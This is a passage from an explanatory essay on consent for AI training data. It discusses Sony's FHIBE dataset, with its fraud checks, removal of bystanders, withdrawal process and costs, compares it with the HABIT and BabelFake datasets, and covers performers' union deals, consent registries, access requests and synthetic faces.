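A signature also doesn't prove that the person who signed is the one in the picture. Vendors offered more money for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave cheats a reason to submit photographs of strangers. Sony's team searched the web for matching pictures, looked for contradictions between forms and photographs, and removed 3,848 images of 1,718 supposed participants. They then checked a random 400 of the remaining 2,017 participants and found pictures of 14 of them (3.5%) online. If that rate holds for the people they didn't check, FHIBE still includes more than 50 people whose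 pictures are also on the web. Some of them probably submitted their own photographs, but others may not know they are in the dataset.

Bystanders had not signed consent forms, so Sony removed them from the pictures. Annotators marked each bystander, and an image generator filled the marked area with plausible background. Sony removed number plates, identity cards and similar details the same way, and staff then checked every picture by hand. About 10% of the pictures needed such changes. Xiang and colleagues preferred this to blurring faces, because a tattoo or a birthmark can identify someone whose face is blurred. They tested software on the pictures before and after the changes and found no significant difference in its performance.

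The generator was a version of Stable Diffusion, whose early versions Stability AI trained on parts of LAION-5B. Sony therefore protected the bystanders in FHIBE with a tool that was probably trained on pictures of people who were never asked for consent. The bystanders are no less protected, but this shows how hard it is to build a dataset that relies on consent at every stage.

### Withdrawing consent

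A participant can withdraw at any time by email or through the FHIBE website, and keeps the payment. Sony checks the person's identity, deletes the pictures and, where possible, replaces them with pictures of someone of similar age and ancestry who uses the same pronouns. It then publishes a new version and emails everyone who downloaded the old one, telling them to delete it. Sony can do this because users must register and accept its terms before downloading, but it doesn't monitor their use of the dataset, so it has to trust them to comply. Participants also agreed that withdrawing could not affect software that other people had already derived from their data.

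Two datasets from 2026 illustrate how much withdrawing consent depends on who was allowed to download the files. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) contains 164 hours of video of people working beside a robot, recorded so that robots can learn to hand things over and keep out of the way. The roughly ten people in the videos were employees who signed a consent form. *BabelFake* (Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, 2026) contains recordings of 496 volunteers speaking five languages, along with deepfakes of them for testing detection software.

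| Dataset | Who can download it | After someone withdraws | Copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | Registered users who accept the terms | Sony handles the request within 30 days and publishes a new version | Users must delete them |
| HABIT | Anyone, under a Creative Commons Attribution licence | The makers remove the person's videos within 14 business days | The makers cannot recall them |
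| BabelFake | Approved academic researchers | The makers leave the person out of future releases | The makers cannot recall them, but recipients must delete the person's data |

Both HABIT and BabelFake told participants about this limit before they signed. It matters most for HABIT, because its licence lets anyone pass copies on, so nobody can have a full list of who holds one. A participant might still have privacy rights against the holders but would first have to find them. HABIT is also meant for training, and deleting someone's videos does not remove the videos' influence from robots already trained on them.

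BabelFake's participants gave up more than FHIBE's but have better protection. Each earned about £6 for about 40 minutes at £9 an hour, and the researchers made an average of 765 fake clips per participant. Anyone who withdraws is also entitled to have every fake that uses their face or voice removed, and the researchers keep a record of recipients so they can pass the request on. Like Sony, though, the researchers can only ask recipients to delete their copies.

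Protection added before release works better, because it applies to every copy. HABIT's consent form allowed the release of recognisable faces, but HABIT blurred them anyway. On each of six tasks, a robot trained on the blurred videos succeeded about as often as one trained on the originals, differing by at most one attempt in twenty. Developers could blur faces whenever the model doesn't need to learn them.

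### What it cost

According to Xiang and colleagues, Sony paid nearly $308,500 for the 28,703 pictures and about $450,000 for quality checks, legal services and a data platform. That is about $758,500 in total, or $73.51 for each of the 10,318 pictures Sony released. The total excludes the salaries of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project, many of them part-time, over two to three years.

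CommonPool's blurring software missed roughly 100 million pictures with faces, according to Hong and colleagues. The table shows what a collection of that size would cost at FHIBE's rates.

| What the rate includes | Cost per picture | 100 million pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All reported costs, per released picture | $73.51 | $7.4 billion |
| Payments to vendors only, per released picture | $29.90 | $3.0 billion |
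| Payments to vendors only, per picture delivered | $10.75 | $1.1 billion |

These are very rough estimates. The legal work and the platform would cost far less per picture in a larger collection, which makes $7.4 billion too high. A training set also may not need the details that participants supplied about themselves and their surroundings, or the outlines of body parts and clothing that professional annotators drew. GeoDE, a dataset of 61,940 pictures that contains no personal information, cost only $1.08 per picture, not counting researchers' time.

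Other factors would raise the cost. FHIBE has about five pictures per person, so 100 million different people would cost about $38 billion at the full rate. Vendors would also have to pay more as they ran out of willing people, and cheating would become more profitable. Nobody has tried to recruit even a million participants under such rules, so the estimate shows only that the cost would probably be in the billions.

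FHIBE's terms allow testing, but allow training only for tools that detect or reduce bias. Sony never intended the dataset for training large models. The terms also forbid users to identify the people shown or to test systems for law enforcement. A few thousand people are enough for some tests. The researchers traced lower accuracy in matching women's faces partly to women's more varied hairstyles, which suggests making the software less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more women's faces. Xiang and colleagues say that collecting data ethically on the scale needed for training remains an open problem.

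The pictures are also less varied than those from the web, because people who photograph themselves for a study tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. On a standard measure of visual variety, FHIBE scored 70, against 86 to 151 for three scraped datasets and 29 to 42 for two earlier consent-based ones. Software often did better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets, so FHIBE may be a slightly easy test.

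Cost is a much stronger objection for general image models than for face recognition. Matching the size of MegaFace's training set, about 4.75 million faces, would cost roughly $350 million at the full rate and probably much less in practice. A large company could afford that but a university team could not, so a strict rule might leave face recognition to the richest developers.

### Releases and registries

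Photographers could ask for consent to AI training when they take a picture. The model releases that professionals already use could list AI training as a separate purpose with its own signature, and specify whether it includes face recognition or digital replicas. FHIBE's consent form is in effect such a release, and people can withdraw their consent. The NO FAKES Act's rules on licences would cover replicas but not training.

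The main difficulty is that a model who needs the work may sign anything the agency gives her. Asking for a separate signature helps only if she can refuse to sign and still keep the job, and lawmakers or agencies would have to guarantee that. Releases also do little for wedding guests, because few photographers ask every guest to sign one, and none can add signatures to the millions of photographs already online.

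With a consent registry, by contrast, people would record their wishes once and developers would check the registry before training. Spawning's "Do Not Train" list does this for particular pictures, and OpenAI's cameo settings for Sora did it for replicas while the product lasted. No existing registry covers a person wherever she appears. A registry that did would require face recognition on every picture, including pictures of people who never registered, as would an objection form for bystanders on Facebook.

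With a registry of people who consent, a developer would use only pictures that registered people had supplied or approved, and would not have to search for anyone or treat silence as permission. The registry would be much smaller than the web, and its operator would face the same kind of fraud that Sony did.

### What performers' unions have negotiated

Unions can bargain over consent rules for all their members at once, and the producer then asks each performer for consent. In the United States, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules on digital replicas in 2023. The employer owns a replica made for a film but needs the performer's consent to use it in another project, and usually has to pay again (SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas*). Like the FHIBE paperwork, the contract separates ownership from consent. Members ratified a new four-year contract in June 2026, with 91.42% of returned ballots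 in favour (SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026)). The new contract adds protections for replicas made without scanning the performer and requires consent before a producer uses a replica to dub a performance into another language (Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries* (2026)).

Training has been harder to negotiate. In 2023 SAG-AFTRA told members that it might return to the subject if courts and the Copyright Office found that training required consent. In Britain the performers' union Equity wanted to bar anyone, including producers, from training AI on performances without informed consent. Screen Daily reported that Pact, which represents producers, answered that it was difficult to agree terms for such an uncertain future. In a non-binding ballot that closed in December 2025, 99.6% of those voting said they would refuse digital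 scanning on set to secure protections. A letter published by 4rfv in 2026 called training a "red line" and rejected any deal without protections for it.

In November 2026, however, Equity recommended an offer without explicit protection against training. Producers would need a performer's permission for each project that used their replica and would have to pay for the use, according to Guardian reporting summarised in EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). Almost 8,000 members could vote until 30 November. Equity's general secretary, Paul Fleming, called the AI terms "the best AI provisions in the business" in Creamer (2026), in *Equity secures AI protections for performers*. That may be true of replicas, but the copyright in a film usually belongs to a producer or studio, which could license the footage to an AI developer, much as the media company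 licensed Yin's recordings. A separate Welsh television agreement goes further on reuse. Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal* reports that nobody may digitally recreate, reuse or exploit a performance without prior informed consent, a rule that could arguably cover training.

Contracts also don't ensure that consent is freely given. SAG-AFTRA told members that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica. A beginner, who can't go elsewhere as easily as a famous actor, may have no real choice. The unions can fairly answer that a beginner bargaining alone would get worse terms, and that the American contract requires fresh consent for other projects even from someone who agreed to the first replica. Neither contract helps people who aren't performers.

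### Access requests and a British personality right

Equity has also threatened to organise large numbers of access requests, in which performers would use their existing right to ask developers for their own data. This would not require a new law. Thousands of requests at once would be expensive to answer and could reveal which companies keep no usable records.

An answer would usually come after the training, though, and a developer with billions of pictures can reply that it cannot tell which ones show the person asking. Performers can overcome this more easily than most people because they can supply the titles and dates of their films, and a union can collect the refusals and take them to the regulator. This helps only if the regulator acts, and Equity's petition calls enforcement of data protection law "completely lacking" (Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*).

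Equity (2026) therefore wants the government to create personality rights as well. Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and other actors supported this in an open letter on 30 November 2026, asking for rights that would also cover politicians and the general public. They wrote that "there are no protections in place", according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). This is an exaggeration, because data protection law already applies to recognisable pictures, but Britain has no general right to one's own image. The letter asks for a right to object to unauthorised replicas, so, like Denmark's bill, it might not cover training that never produces a replica.

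### Synthetic faces

Developers could train on computer-generated faces that belong to no real person. They would then need consent only from the people whose pictures or scans were used to build the face generator. Sony's team based some of FHIBE's labels on one such dataset, Face Synthetics.

However, a generator trained on scraped photographs still depends on people who never agreed, and it may reproduce some of their faces. A developer could avoid this by training the generator only on photographs of volunteers, perhaps thousands of people instead of millions. Their consent form would have to explain that the generator could produce faces resembling theirs. The generated images might still be poor training data, since a few thousand faces cannot show everything that happens in real photographs. Xiang and colleagues make a similar criticism of synthetic data used to test models for bias.

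Performers have a different objection, which is that a convincing synthetic actor could take a real one's job without imitating anyone in particular. In SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract, producers state that they don't intend to use synthetic performers in human roles unless those performers bring "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. This is a weak promise, since a producer could argue that saving money adds value. For a private person like the wedding guest, a synthetic face in the training set is still better than her own.
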